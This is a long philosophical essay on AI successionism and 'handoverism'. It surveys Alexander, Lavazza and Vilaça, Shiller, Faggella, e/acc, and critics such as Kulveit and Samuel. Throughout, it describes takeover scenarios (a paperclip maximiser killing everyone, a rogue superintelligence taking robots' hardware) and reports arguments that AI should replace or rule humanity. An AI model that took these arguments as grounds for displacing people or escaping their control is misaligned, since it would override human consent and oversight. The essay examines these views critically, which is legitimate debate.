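Whether a future is worth having depends almost entirely on the column. An alien firm's paperclips would be no worse than ours, and they might be less embarrassing because we wouldn't be responsible for them.

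Human origin seems to matter somewhat in choosing between the two good futures. If the robots and the visitors were equally admirable and either could have an empty Earth, many people would probably choose the robots, much as they would leave a house to a niece rather than an equally deserving stranger. But the preference is mild, and it depends on how much of human culture the robots have kept. Visitors who had dug up our libraries and come to love Schubert might feel closer to us than robots that had deleted his music to save space.

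The opponent of successionism who imagined chimpanzees giving way to admirable llamas would object to the whole exercise. She would agree that the visitors' civilisation was well worth having, but say that humans had lost just as much as if nobody had come. Her view is compatible with the table, which sorts futures by their value and not by whose they are. But if she's right, a good character isn't enough to make the robots our future, and the paperclip maximiser shows that being made by humans isn't enough by itself either.

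### The fleet

Alexander uses aliens to test whether siding with humanity is speciesist. In his scenario, scientists detect a huge fleet heading for Earth and intercept messages showing that the crew plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably have hopes and dreams like ours. Alexander asks whether we should destroy them if we can think of a clever trick, such as microbes or a computer virus. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. He doubts that this would be any more speciesist than it would have been racist for Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out.

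His reason is that basic rights to life, liberty and property override questions about who is superior. He adds that if the aliens want to kill us, "they're not as superior to us as they think". He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace humans by force.

A strict utilitarian might distrust this reaction. Fighting back deters future invaders, so we may have a deep instinct to resist that makes little sense in a single encounter where resistance would cause more suffering than surrender. But people may resist without having to show that resistance produces the best outcome. A woman attacked by two people, for example, may defend herself even if doing so harms more people than it protects.

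Refusing to build dangerous AI successors is even easier to justify, because it kills nobody, while destroying the fleet would kill its crew.

The fleet obviously doesn't belong with the kind visitors, even though both have consciousness, art and curiosity, so the traits we value must also include decency towards those who are already here.

### The traits on Alexander's list

Alexander discusses four things that he hopes Page and the accelerationists are thinking about, and he has doubts about each.

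His first concern is consciousness, and he says that erasing it from the universe forever would feel like a loss, "maybe a total loss". If we're lucky, any information processing intelligent enough to outcompete us will be conscious. If we're unlucky, only a few kinds of processing produce consciousness, and an AI that outcompetes us might not use any of them. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that AIs have nothing similar. This is weak evidence that AIs lack consciousness, because nobody knows whether the waves help produce it or merely accompany it in brains.

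Consciousness isn't enough either. Suppose the paperclip maximiser felt a burst of joy with every paperclip. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would have to call its galaxy magnificent, while most people would think it only a little better than the original. If it felt agony instead, we should much prefer the unconscious version.

Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model like GPT already run at once, but he isn't sure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. A hive mind might be happy and curious for a billion years, but it could never have a friend or be generous to anyone. It would also have nobody to tell it that it was wrong, which matters if its makers gave it slightly bad values.

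Alexander groups art, science, philosophy and curiosity together. An AI would need some of these for nearly any goal, since even a paperclip maximiser has to study physics. But humans may make art largely to impress each other, and he thinks music is an accidental by-product of the way our brains developed. An AI with no one to impress might never make any art, and ruthless optimisation for some other goal could remove whatever artistic impulse it had. Science would suffer too, because a paperclip maximiser would stop investigating any question whose answer couldn't improve production.

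It seems snobbish to value a contented creature less for having no music, since dogs have none and their happiness still counts. Robert Adams gave a better reason to care about art, which is that distant generations carry on our projects. For that purpose, it matters a good deal whether we would recognise what they were doing. The comparison with *Ulysses* understates the difficulty, because a baby born 30,000 years ago and brought up in Dublin could probably have read the book. If we could never be taught to see the point of an AI's art, we would be handing over the galaxy with very little evidence that it was art.

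Alexander is most confident about the last question, whether humans and AIs will merge. He thinks they won't by default. People have never merged with their swords, guns, cars or laptops. Surgeons could implant a sword in somebody's arm, but it would be a terrible idea. A chip that lets you do sums by thinking isn't much better than a calculator in your hand, and a real merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be yours. A merger might not help for long, either. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but today the human adds nothing.

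The chess example shows that merging wouldn't keep humans competitive, though people might want it for other reasons, such as living longer, just as deaf people get cochlear implants in order to hear. But if Alexander is right, merged people will be rare, and his optimistic story, in which they help settle the galaxy, is less likely than it sounds.

He concludes that the AIs he would be comfortable ceding the future to won't appear by default, and that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust. The two goals overlap, since nobody should be proud of a murderer. But a completely obedient AI with no inner life might be fully trustworthy and still be a worthless heir, because it would keep carrying out its last instructions on an empty planet.

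### Robots for a dying planet

In all of these cases except the kind visitors', the newcomers meet living humans, and much of the trouble comes from that. A fallback plan tries to avoid this trouble by providing an heir only if humans are doomed anyway. The idea already turns up in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found two speakers who thought AI would make extinction less likely by spreading life. One such argument is that AI-led missions could leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, preserving something of humanity if it died out on Earth.

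Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose something much more active, a population of humanoid robots to take our place. They don't regard human extinction as desirable. They think sentient life has value in itself and that humans contribute most of it, so if we are alone in the universe, our disappearance might remove nearly everything of value from it. If some of that can be rescued, they think we should try. Their conditions are roughly these:

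- The threat develops slowly, as a ruined climate or a series of incurable epidemics might. A sudden nuclear war would leave no time, unless people had already stored a small number of robots.
- Humans can't reverse the threat or move to another planet.
- The heirs are at least conscious or rational.
- They have our better tendencies, such as reason, a reluctance to harm others and a liking for what humans like, without our antisocial ones.
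- Since people would never agree on the details, a machine-learning algorithm chooses the traits, and also which humans the robots should copy.

Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a family buys a robot, Klara, as a companion for their sick daughter, Josie. Her mother plans for Klara to impersonate her if she dies. They imagine robots that learn someone's posture, voice, knowledge and affections in this way, and receive the person's memories as stories, pictures, sounds and smells. Other robots wouldn't copy a specific person, and would have average human psychology plus whatever the algorithm added.

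In the novel, Josie recovers and the plan is never carried out. Klara decides that she could never have continued Josie, however accurate the copy, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her. This is a serious problem for a robot backup of humanity, because the people who loved the originals would die too.

Nobody could build billions of these robots, so the plan also needs a way to choose whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to copy only the young and whether to leave out criminals. They consider writers and artists, who can express many feelings, and old people, who have had many experiences. They doubt that a society of kind, submissive Klaras would be the best one, since toughness is sometimes useful. They suggest giving the robots a limited lifespan, which would push them to build new ones.

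Handing these questions to an algorithm doesn't remove the disagreement. Somebody has to decide which data it learns from and what counts as a good result, and people who can't agree about virtue are unlikely to agree about that. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that we already leave complicated matters to experts, and that people could vote to rely on the algorithm. A vote would at least make it legitimate. In a later exchange, *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), they accept that nobody can select the traits from a neutral point of view, and that the robots wouldn't be guaranteed to build an ideal society. They think the robots would start out less selfish than us, but that nobody could predict how they would behave in an environment where humans can't live.

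### Whether the robots have to be conscious

The heirs have to be conscious *or* rational, so robots with no experiences would qualify. Lavazza and Vilaça admit that such robots wouldn't preserve everything valuable about a human world, but give several reasons to think they would preserve part of it. The robots would go on acquiring knowledge. They might behave very well, as Klara does when she gives up a component she needs in the hope of saving Josie. And they might one day restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution from simple organisms towards beings like us, so that the Earth could recover its full value.

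Restarting life would be magnificent, but the robots would then be valuable for the life they brought back. People would have a reason to build them even if they were nothing like us, and it would be odd to call them humanity's heirs when their job was to create the heirs. Restarted evolution also wouldn't necessarily produce humans. Robots trying to bring humans back would do better with stored DNA and some way to raise the first babies.

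The philosopher Alexandre Erler replied to this proposal in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the commentary that likens an unconscious life to endless sleepwalking. He also imagines a planet of systems like AlphaZero, each raising chess, science or some other field to new heights, with nobody to notice. Such a planet does not seem much better than an empty one.

Erler concludes that the case for robot heirs is far stronger if the robots are conscious, so anyone who takes that case seriously should want to know how to build conscious machines and test for consciousness. A test might involve asking a robot about reincarnation or swapping bodies with someone else. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that an advanced language model could easily pass. The last humans would have to decide whether the robots were conscious, and they couldn't correct a mistake.

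### Insurance against extinction

Erler calls the plan an insurance policy and thinks it reasonable to have one, because nobody can promise to prevent every disaster. But he worries that the proposal accepts extinction too quickly, and that the money and effort might be better spent on avoiding it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that humanity can do both.

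They can do both if the resources don't compete, but a robot backup is a strange sort of insurance. Fire insurance helps the owner of the house, and life insurance pays a family that already exists and needs the money after the policyholder dies. With the backup, everyone who took out the policy would be dead, and the beneficiaries would exist only because of it. The backup may still be worth building, for the same reason that it can be good to create happy people, but it can't be for the sake of anyone who would otherwise have suffered.

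A robot backup works worst against AI itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of robot successors might be able to stop a superintelligence that turned on humanity. Erler points out that anyone who could build such a network would already have solved the problem of making powerful AI safe, and the network should then be able to save the humans too. Robots that couldn't stop the rogue AI would survive only if it let them. Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence would probably seek ever more computing power, and the robots' hardware would be a source of it.

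Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI might itself be a "super-successor". Humans created and educated it, so it would embody much of what we have been and done, even if it wasn't the heir we wanted. They compare it with Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. This is the lineage argument again, and the paperclip maximiser is one such rogue AI. Cain's descendants could be good because they were human and had inherited far more than his crime, whereas copies of the paperclip maximiser would inherit its goal. Erler gives the example of an AI that infects everybody with cancer to find a cure as fast as possible, and sees little reason to expect a system designed only as a tool to have the qualities of a good heir.

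In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça say that the best AI for rescuing humanity would be "a perfect zombie", which follows orders blindly and has no consciousness or freedom. It would make a safe servant but would not preserve the value that humans have. So they seem to agree that a good rescuer and a good heir are different machines.

They then suggest that the heirs could be hybrids of electronics and organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue. Hybrids would be biologically closer to us, but nobody knows whether that would make them conscious. The idea also fits badly with the scenario, which uses robots because the Earth has become uninhabitable for carbon-based life. If engineers could keep brain tissue alive in sealed containers for centuries, they could perhaps do the same for some people.

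The plan's best feature is that the robots displace nobody, but they would have to be ready before the last humans died, and if the threat were slow, they might share the world with humans for decades. If people were wrong about the threat, humanity would have built a capable, long-lived population of rivals for no reason. Having an heir might also make it easier for governments to give up on the victims.

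### Shiller's case for not waiting

The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks we shouldn't wait for a disaster. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues as follows:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and unreasonable desires.
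3. So we could make beings whose lives were far better than ours, and who used fewer resources.
4. We should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when it costs us comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist.
5. So, once we can make such beings, we should bring about the end of the human race and give them the resources.

He doesn't want anybody to use force or commit suicide. Humans could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether this is an obligation, and says only that it would be the good and decent thing to do. People who wanted to have children could still have them. But a few communities that went on having children would be enough to keep the species going, so the extinction he describes would happen only if everyone agreed to it, or at least everyone who wants to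 have babies.

Shiller defends the fourth step by starting from a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so a different policy would produce different people. Those who live in the ruined climate couldn't say that our policy had made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. If the policy is still wrong, he argues, it must be because we chose a future with less wellbeing when we could have had one with more. In that case it seems arbitrary to forbid choosing less wellbeing without also requiring us to choose more.

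The argument is good, though the fourth step asks for sacrifices only when they are comparatively small. Shiller says the last humans needn't despair, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. But for many people, having no grandchildren would be among the worst things that could happen. He calls this attachment understandable and compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Even if it were a bias, losing what you love would still hurt, so that pain should count as part of the sacrifice.

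He answers three other objections. If imperfection makes lives richer, we could design beings with the right amount of it, including some who look for love and usually fail because they are neurotic. If medicine could perfect humans, they would still need food, land and space. If humans add to the world's diversity, artificial beings could be far more varied, and we could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities. In the last reply, he concedes that his argument doesn't require extinction. It supports having far fewer humans, and a reader could accept it and still think that losing all of them would be a disaster.

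His second step also looks weaker than it did in 2017, now that GPT-4o has made choices that value people's lives differently depending on their nationality. It may be possible to build minds without our vices, but developers can't yet reliably keep particular vices out.

*Eigenism* (2026) argues against the general idea of replacing people. It connects the idea to Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In the AI version, we would replace human civilisation with a vast number of barely happy AIs. The paper argues that wellbeing has moral weight only if it is connected to the rest of a community, and that these AIs would share almost none of our history, projects or relationships. On its view, AIs that took up particular roles and formed lasting relationships would be welcome,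 but the sudden arrival of many interchangeable ones would not.

This doesn't quite answer Shiller, whose beings have much better lives than ours, not barely tolerable ones. If they could also fall in love and make friends, their wellbeing would be connected to each other's from the start, though not to ours. It also seems wrong to say that strangers matter less because they share none of our history, since that would apply to remote peoples as well as robots. But the point about connection is a strong account of what *we* would lose by being replaced.

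Shiller calls his artificial beings our children, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Suppose the kind visitors arrived while we were still here, and would have better lives on Earth than our grandchildren would. If all that matters is how good the lives are, we should stop having babies and leave Earth to the visitors. If Shiller replied that we owe more to beings we have made, he would need the lineage argument and a reason to believe it.

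### Being killed, and there being nobody left

These proposals are easier to compare if we separate two fears about extinction. One is that everyone alive might die early, in pain and terror, and the other is that there would be no more people. The two usually go together, but if every couple freely decided not to have children, the species would disappear without anyone dying early.

Some philosophers think only the harm to living people matters. Jan Narveson, for example, held that we should make people happy but have no duty to make happy people, so a voluntary end to humanity would not be wrong. Others think the absence of people is a much greater loss. Parfit compared peace, a war that killed 99% of humanity and a war that killed everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would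 also prevent all future generations. Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. David Benatar holds almost the opposite view, that coming into existence is always a harm and a world without people would be better, but he also thinks it would be wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

What an heir could make up for depends on what the loss is:

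| The loss | Who would stress it | What an heir could do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive dies early | Nearly everybody | Nothing |
| Future happiness never exists | Sidgwick, and others who want as much happiness as possible | Replace all of it, if the heir is conscious and happy, whoever made it |
| Science, art and other projects stop | Adams | Continue the projects that it cares about |
| There are no more humans | People who are partial to humanity | Soften the loss at most |
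| No loss in the absence itself | Narveson | There is nothing to replace |
| The absence is an improvement | Benatar | Make things worse, if the heir can suffer |

The first row is the most certain. When a child dies and her parents have another, the new child may bring them great happiness, but nobody thinks she makes up for her sister's death. A copy that preserved the person's mind, as an upload is supposed to, might be an exception, but a robot that had only learned to imitate the person by watching her would not be.

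So Lavazza and Vilaça's robots could do nothing about the deaths, and they help only if extinction involves some further loss. Shiller's proposal involves no early deaths, and his case depends on whether happier beings can replace everything that would disappear with us. People who value only happiness can say yes, but people who love humanity in particular can't, and a pleasant ending makes little difference to them. Alexander's paperclip maximiser kills everyone and replaces nothing, so it is a disaster on all of these views except Benatar's, and even he would condemn the killing.

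An heir might also benefit people who are still alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your peaceful death. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do, because cancer research, novels and political reform make sense only if others will come after us. He calls these later people our "collective afterlife". Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that robots with human-like lives could provide a collective afterlife too, and so make our lives more meaningful.

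If he's right, even Narveson could have a reason to want artificial heirs, since they would benefit living people. A cancer researcher wouldn't find much comfort in robots that don't get cancer, but a mathematician might be delighted to think that someone would finish her proof. Her comfort would depend on her beliefs about the robots, though, and those might be wrong. If only the last humans' peace of mind mattered, robots that merely seemed to love mathematics would do just as well as robots that really did, as long as those humans never found out.

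## The Worthy Successor movement and the reaction to it

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI market research firm Emerj, thinks the most important question about AI is what sort of successor we build. He believes humanity won't control the future forever and shouldn't try to, so people ought to work out what kind of being would deserve to control it. He calls such a being a worthy successor, meaning a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

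In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, an episode of his podcast with the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher Richard Ngo, Faggella describes the series as exploring intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The word "deserve" separates him from Hanson, who considers AIs our descendants whatever they are like, and from Sutton, who expects them to gain power whatever we think of them.

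### The flame and the torch

At a gathering in San Francisco in June 2025, Faggella said a successor must have two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a biological term for the way a cell keeps rebuilding itself. Faggella uses the term to mean a mind's ability to keep developing and to discover kinds of experience and value that don't exist yet.

The second trait comes from Faggella's idea of "potentia", a term he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. Shapiro (2026), a critic who once believed in succession himself, says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that, as far as he can tell, it means "the spark of life". Faggella means it more broadly, as all the powers that living things use to keep themselves going, such as sight, flight and language. Evolution has been adding to these powers since the first cells. Faggella thinks that most possible powers don't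 exist yet, and that a worthy successor would keep adding to them.

Neither trait requires a human maker. At his New York symposium that September, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? On this view, a machine without experience would not be an heir even if humans built it, which rules out the paperclip maximiser. In an interview for *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), he spent part of the conversation on succession scenarios to avoid, which he would have no need to discuss if he thought human origin was enough. He also told a reporter in 2025 that his group was for slowing AI down, if anything. That follows from his criteria, because nobody yet knows how to build either trait into a machine on purpose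 or how to check that it is there.

The flame is a better image for coexistence than for replacement, because you can light one torch from another without putting out the first. Faggella needs a separate reason why humanity should end or stop leading the way, and the likeliest is that humans and machines would compete for resources. The image also suggests descent, since each flame comes from an earlier one, but conscious machines wouldn't get their consciousness from us in that way. If running the right program makes a computer conscious, it would be just as conscious if aliens had written the program.

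The two traits also leave out how a successor treats others. The crew of Alexander's invading fleet could have both, and a mind that kept discovering new kinds of experience might discover new kinds of agony. Faggella can point out that his definition also asks for moral value, but then the two traits aren't the whole test, and the hardest part is still unwritten. The definition also depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, and it doesn't say whose preference decides if you want a certain AI to rule and your neighbour is appalled by it.

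In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella interviews the cosmologist Martin Rees, who thinks humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new era of intelligent design. The title makes consciousness the condition for stepping aside. That condition is weaker than Faggella's own, and people don't step aside for dogs, although dogs are conscious. Perhaps Rees means that machines would overtake us anyway and that consciousness would remove the main objection to them, which is an easier claim to accept.

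### The symposium in New York

The symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who attended and wrote the fullest account of it, in Vox, reports that people came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the ideas presented there.

So did Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us," he told the audience. Faggella called him brave and said he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella's talk, in which he mocked the idea of tying our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes", got loud applause.

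Carson's option is strong as long as the tool has no experiences, and Faggella wouldn't regard an unconscious machine as worthy. The two could therefore agree, for example, to keep unconscious AI as a tool and not to build conscious AI until people had decided what they would owe it. They would still disagree about whether to build it eventually.

The guests who went on to drinks on a hotel balcony disagreed among themselves as well. Some were transhumanists, who want to improve the human species and keep some version of it going. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. The researcher who took comfort in AIs having learned from human text was a posthumanist. A biologist wanted AI to work out the best way of merging with people and then to control its own evolution, and by extension ours. He said that only a select group of humans would make it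 through. Some of his successors would be people who had lived through the change, which is the strongest family connection possible, but his plan would still be unfair because it would leave out most living people.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, asks far less of a successor than Faggella does. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computers before founding the AI hardware company Extropic, started it in 2022 under the name Based Beff Jezos. He describes it as a "meta-religion" that involves "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. The reasoning in its early writings goes roughly like this:

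1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing energy and using it to grow, such as living things and civilisations.
2. More intelligent systems are better at this.
3. So the universe tends towards greater intelligence.
4. So we should help it along by building powerful AI as fast as we can.

Even if the first three steps were right, the fourth wouldn't follow. Rusting is also physically favoured, but nobody feels obliged to promote it. If using energy were what mattered, we ought to admire the Sun, which gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as our civilisation uses. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* makes a similar complaint about theories that maximise some physical quantity, arguing that if the mathematics implies that a uniform cloud of gas is the best possible universe, we should be extremely sceptical of the mathematics. Verdon can answer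 that he wants intelligence rather than just heat, but that is a preference about what the universe should contain, and it doesn't follow from physics.

Verdon writes that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Bostrom and Faggella don't think value depends on biology either, though Verdon's line is the part that gets quoted as shocking. The important difference is what they would use as the test instead. Faggella would want to know that a machine was conscious before giving it the future. Verdon may hope for conscious successors too, since the early e/acc writings speak of carrying the light of consciousness to the stars, but a movement that has faith in the process has no reason to check. Someone who trusted the universe's direction would have to call the result progress even if the fastest-growing AIs turned out to feel nothing, an outcome Faggella would call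 a catastrophe.

Palladium's critique *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) goes further, arguing that if we take the idea of human-level AI seriously, e/acc amounts to speeding up the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines. This is an inference about where the programme leads, and many people who put "e/acc" in their social media profiles probably wanted cheaper energy and fewer regulations. Samuel mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" and that Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, backed Verdon's company. Samuel also mentions that Altman told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me", which is a boast about speed rather than a claim about who should inherit the Earth.

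Ginevra Davis is more explicit in "The Silicon Man", an essay that Teslo considers the best account of the wish to be replaced. Davis suggests that making our successors may be humanity's purpose, and that "man evolved to mine the silicon". At most, she can claim that people could choose this purpose. They could also choose others, and a purpose that a few people adopt doesn't bind everyone else who would be replaced with them.

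### How many people think this

No published survey seems to have counted how many AI developers would welcome or accept succession. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI were likely to be. But it gave human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so respondents who would be happy with extinction had no obvious way to say so.

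People cite impressions instead. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, refers to "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who would find it acceptable for AI to supplant us. The figure probably goes back to the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. He has written that, as he remembers it, more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk argued that human extinction from AI would be morally okay, and about another 5% argued that it would be good. His recollection is useful because he has had many such conversations, but it covers only people who were willing to discuss extinction with him, and the comment applies the figure to everyone in AI development.

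Other impressions of how common successionism is contradict each other. The post *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a "large fraction" of the AI safety community endorses replacement by a sufficiently aligned AI. Parekh reports that Alexander thinks almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. They may both be right, because Alexander is talking about AIs that rule at humans' expense, while the post includes people who would choose a gentle replacement because it did more good. Samuel says that successionism is "not a fringe view". Teslo, who had spent a few weeks talking to people in and around the labs, says it doesn't seem common, although she had overheard people say it would be fine for humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

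David Price's essay on the "cheerful apocalyptics", which Landymore also covers, is a different and better kind of evidence, because Price got named people such as Sutton to state their views. His interviews show that some eminent researchers hold the view, but not how common it is, because he looked for people who held it.

Parekh reports a guess by Teslo about AI safety people who don't work at the labs: between 30 and 40 percent of them accept handoverism in one form or another, meaning that they think humans should or will put AI in control. She thinks the share is higher among people in core roles inside the labs. Most of these people want humanity to survive, and many of them work on AI safety for that reason, so the figure doesn't measure how many would be content to see humanity end.

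### Relief for the people building it

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher in Prague who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, offered an explanation for why it might be more common in AI companies than elsewhere. He argues that some ideas spread because they help people predict things, like the idea that dark clouds mean rain, and others because they relieve a conflict between beliefs a person already holds.

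Many people who build AI think of themselves as decent and also suspect that their work could be disastrous. Psychologists call the discomfort of holding such conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance. Kulveit claims that when a whole community feels it, people will pass on any story that eases it, true or not. In the ideal story, AI developers are heroes on the right side of history and the future is good. Successionism fits this description, and people can accept it without believing that AI is safe, because if machines are our rightful heirs, even losing control to them can count as a happy ending.

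Kulveit adds that chatbots may now spread gentler versions of the idea. Personas that claim to be conscious, or that form close bonds with users, are more likely to keep users' attention. These personas often talk about humans and AI as partners in the evolution of the cosmos. He isn't sure how much difference this makes.

Several readers replied that the origin of a belief doesn't refute it. A woman may believe her husband is faithful mainly because the alternative is unbearable, and still be right. Belief in AI catastrophe can be explained in a similar way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of its appeal is the feeling of possessing a secret, momentous insight, and Kulveit admits that its spread is also a strange and interesting case. If such explanations were enough to dismiss an idea, each side could dismiss the other's.

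Kulveit thinks arguments probably aren't the main reason people accept successionism. He says questions about what makes a future good are so hard that a clever person can find a profound-sounding reason for almost any position, and that close to no philosophers endorse the successionism he has in mind. One exception is Shiller, a philosopher who published his case for replacement in 2017. Knowing what Shiller might have found comforting doesn't show which step of his argument is wrong.

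Sutton is also a hard case for the theory. If successionism spreads by soothing people who fear what they are building, it should be strongest among worried developers, but Sutton thinks the fear of AI is exaggerated. Kulveit could reply that Sutton is calm because he has accepted the story. That may be true, but if both worry and calm count as evidence for the theory, it predicts little.

The explanation is most useful against arguments from authority. Suppose a careful survey did find that a tenth of AI developers accepted succession. If building something dangerous would make people drift towards this view whether or not it were true, then finding it among developers is weak evidence for it, even though they know the technology. The same goes for bankers who think that high pay for bankers is good for everyone.

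### Valuable to whom?

Samuel's reply to the successionists, that value is always value to someone, applies to Faggella too. When he asks whether humanity is the best carrier of the most precious thing in the universe, she asks who it is precious to. She recalls a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one reading "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She thinks people in AI have forgotten the second message.

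Conscious successors would be valuable to themselves, but they don't exist yet. So Samuel's premise gives living people grounds to object to being replaced, but it gives no such grounds to machines that are never created.

But the premise that something can be bad only by being bad for someone makes it hard to say what is wrong with the climate policy in Shiller's example, since its victims would otherwise never have been born. Samuel might say that the policy is bad for us, because we care about the people who come later. But the researcher on the balcony also cares about what comes later, and he values succession. If value is always value to someone, his view counts, but so does that of the vast majority who, as Samuel says, are "definitely not okay with it". On her argument, successionists can't claim to speak for the universe. They are a few people with an unusual preference, and they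 would need everyone else's consent to act on it.

She still agrees with successionists that human beings won't look the same in a thousand or a million years, so she says people who dislike the successionists' answer to what our species should become need a better one.

Pope Leo XIV gave the best-known recent answer in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026. Its subtitle, according to Vatican News' *Pensar, colaborar, aprender*, refers to safeguarding the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. In the passage Samuel quotes, Leo says that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity and that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". She reads this as accepting technology that cures diseases but rejecting technology that enhances the species. Revkin's *What to Think and Do as the Pope and an AI Founder* reports that on the day of the launch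 the Pope also said AI "needs to be disarmed". Brad Allenby of Arizona State University, one of Revkin's guests, seemed doubtful that this would happen, since governments fear falling behind in military AI more than they fear AI itself.

Catholic teaching gives a reason to reject the lineage argument however good AI becomes. It holds that people have dignity because God made them in his image, so a baby and a genius have it equally, and a machine can't gain a stronger claim by being more intelligent. A Vatican document of January 2025 says that AI should be seen as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Christians have long distinguished children from products. The Nicene Creed calls Christ "begotten, not made", because what a father begets shares his nature, while what he makes, such as a chair, does not. A Christian could therefore accept that humans made AI out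 of everything they know and still deny that it is their child. Readers who don't believe in God will want another reason why a conscious machine should lack dignity, and the distinction between begetting and making is hard to apply to something that learns to talk by studying people.

Samuel objects to the encyclical on the grounds that "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are changing what we pay attention to. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older view, that the category is fixed, "the naive version of humanism". But a duty to remain profoundly human need not rule out such changes. The Pope could mean that people should go on loving, praying and looking after the sick, as they did through earlier changes in diet.

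Andrew Maynard, another of Revkin's guests, objects to talk of kinship from the opposite direction. He thinks it's a mistake to compare AI with human intelligence at all, because it is "absolutely an alien form of intelligence" that is increasingly in charge of things our lives depend on. Language models come from human writing, so "alien" can't describe their origin, but it could describe how they work, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a machine with a power grid.

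### Handing over without an heir

In November 2026 a related word, "handoverism", became more widely known. Teslo's essay appeared on the 11th, and five days later the investor Bill Gurley told his followers that everyone thinking about AI should know the term. Many people then treated it as a synonym for successionism. Parekh reports that Alexander had distinguished the two a month earlier in the essay "Against Against Handover". Alexander uses "successionist" for someone who thinks AI should rule the Earth even if that tramples on human interests, and "handoverist" for someone who puts human interests first and thinks that putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve them.

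A handover would still be succession, but it wouldn't require anyone to regard the AI as an heir. The AI would be more like a trustee appointed by a rich man who is too ill to manage his affairs. A trustee controls the money but has to spend it on him, while an heir can spend it on herself. The trustee doesn't have to be related to him. Similarly, people who favor a handover care whether an AI is competent and loyal, and it makes no difference to them whether it descends from us or is even conscious.

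| View | Whom the transfer is for | What the AI must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Worthy successor | The future of conscious life in general | Conscious, and able to keep developing |
| Effective accelerationism | The growth of intelligence | Capable of spreading and growing |
| Forethought's handoff | Whoever exists, as far as the good requires | Able to work out what is good and act on it |
| Handoverism | Living humans and their children | Loyal to human interests, and very competent |

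People disagree about what a good handover would look like. Many mention Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a civilisation where humans want for nothing. Musk worried in 2015 that we would end up as the AI's pet Labrador, but according to the survey of founders' statements that Parekh cites, he has since come to accept that prospect. Alexander's essay describes several arrangements, and Parekh gives their names as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the last, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Alexander seems to prefer this one.

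Teslo thinks the promised utopia is closer to a dystopia. She asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Her objections are about control, and they would apply just as strongly to an AI that loved us. A patient whose trustee spends every penny on his comfort still can't decide what to do with his life, and if the arrangement is permanent, he won't regain that power even if he recovers.

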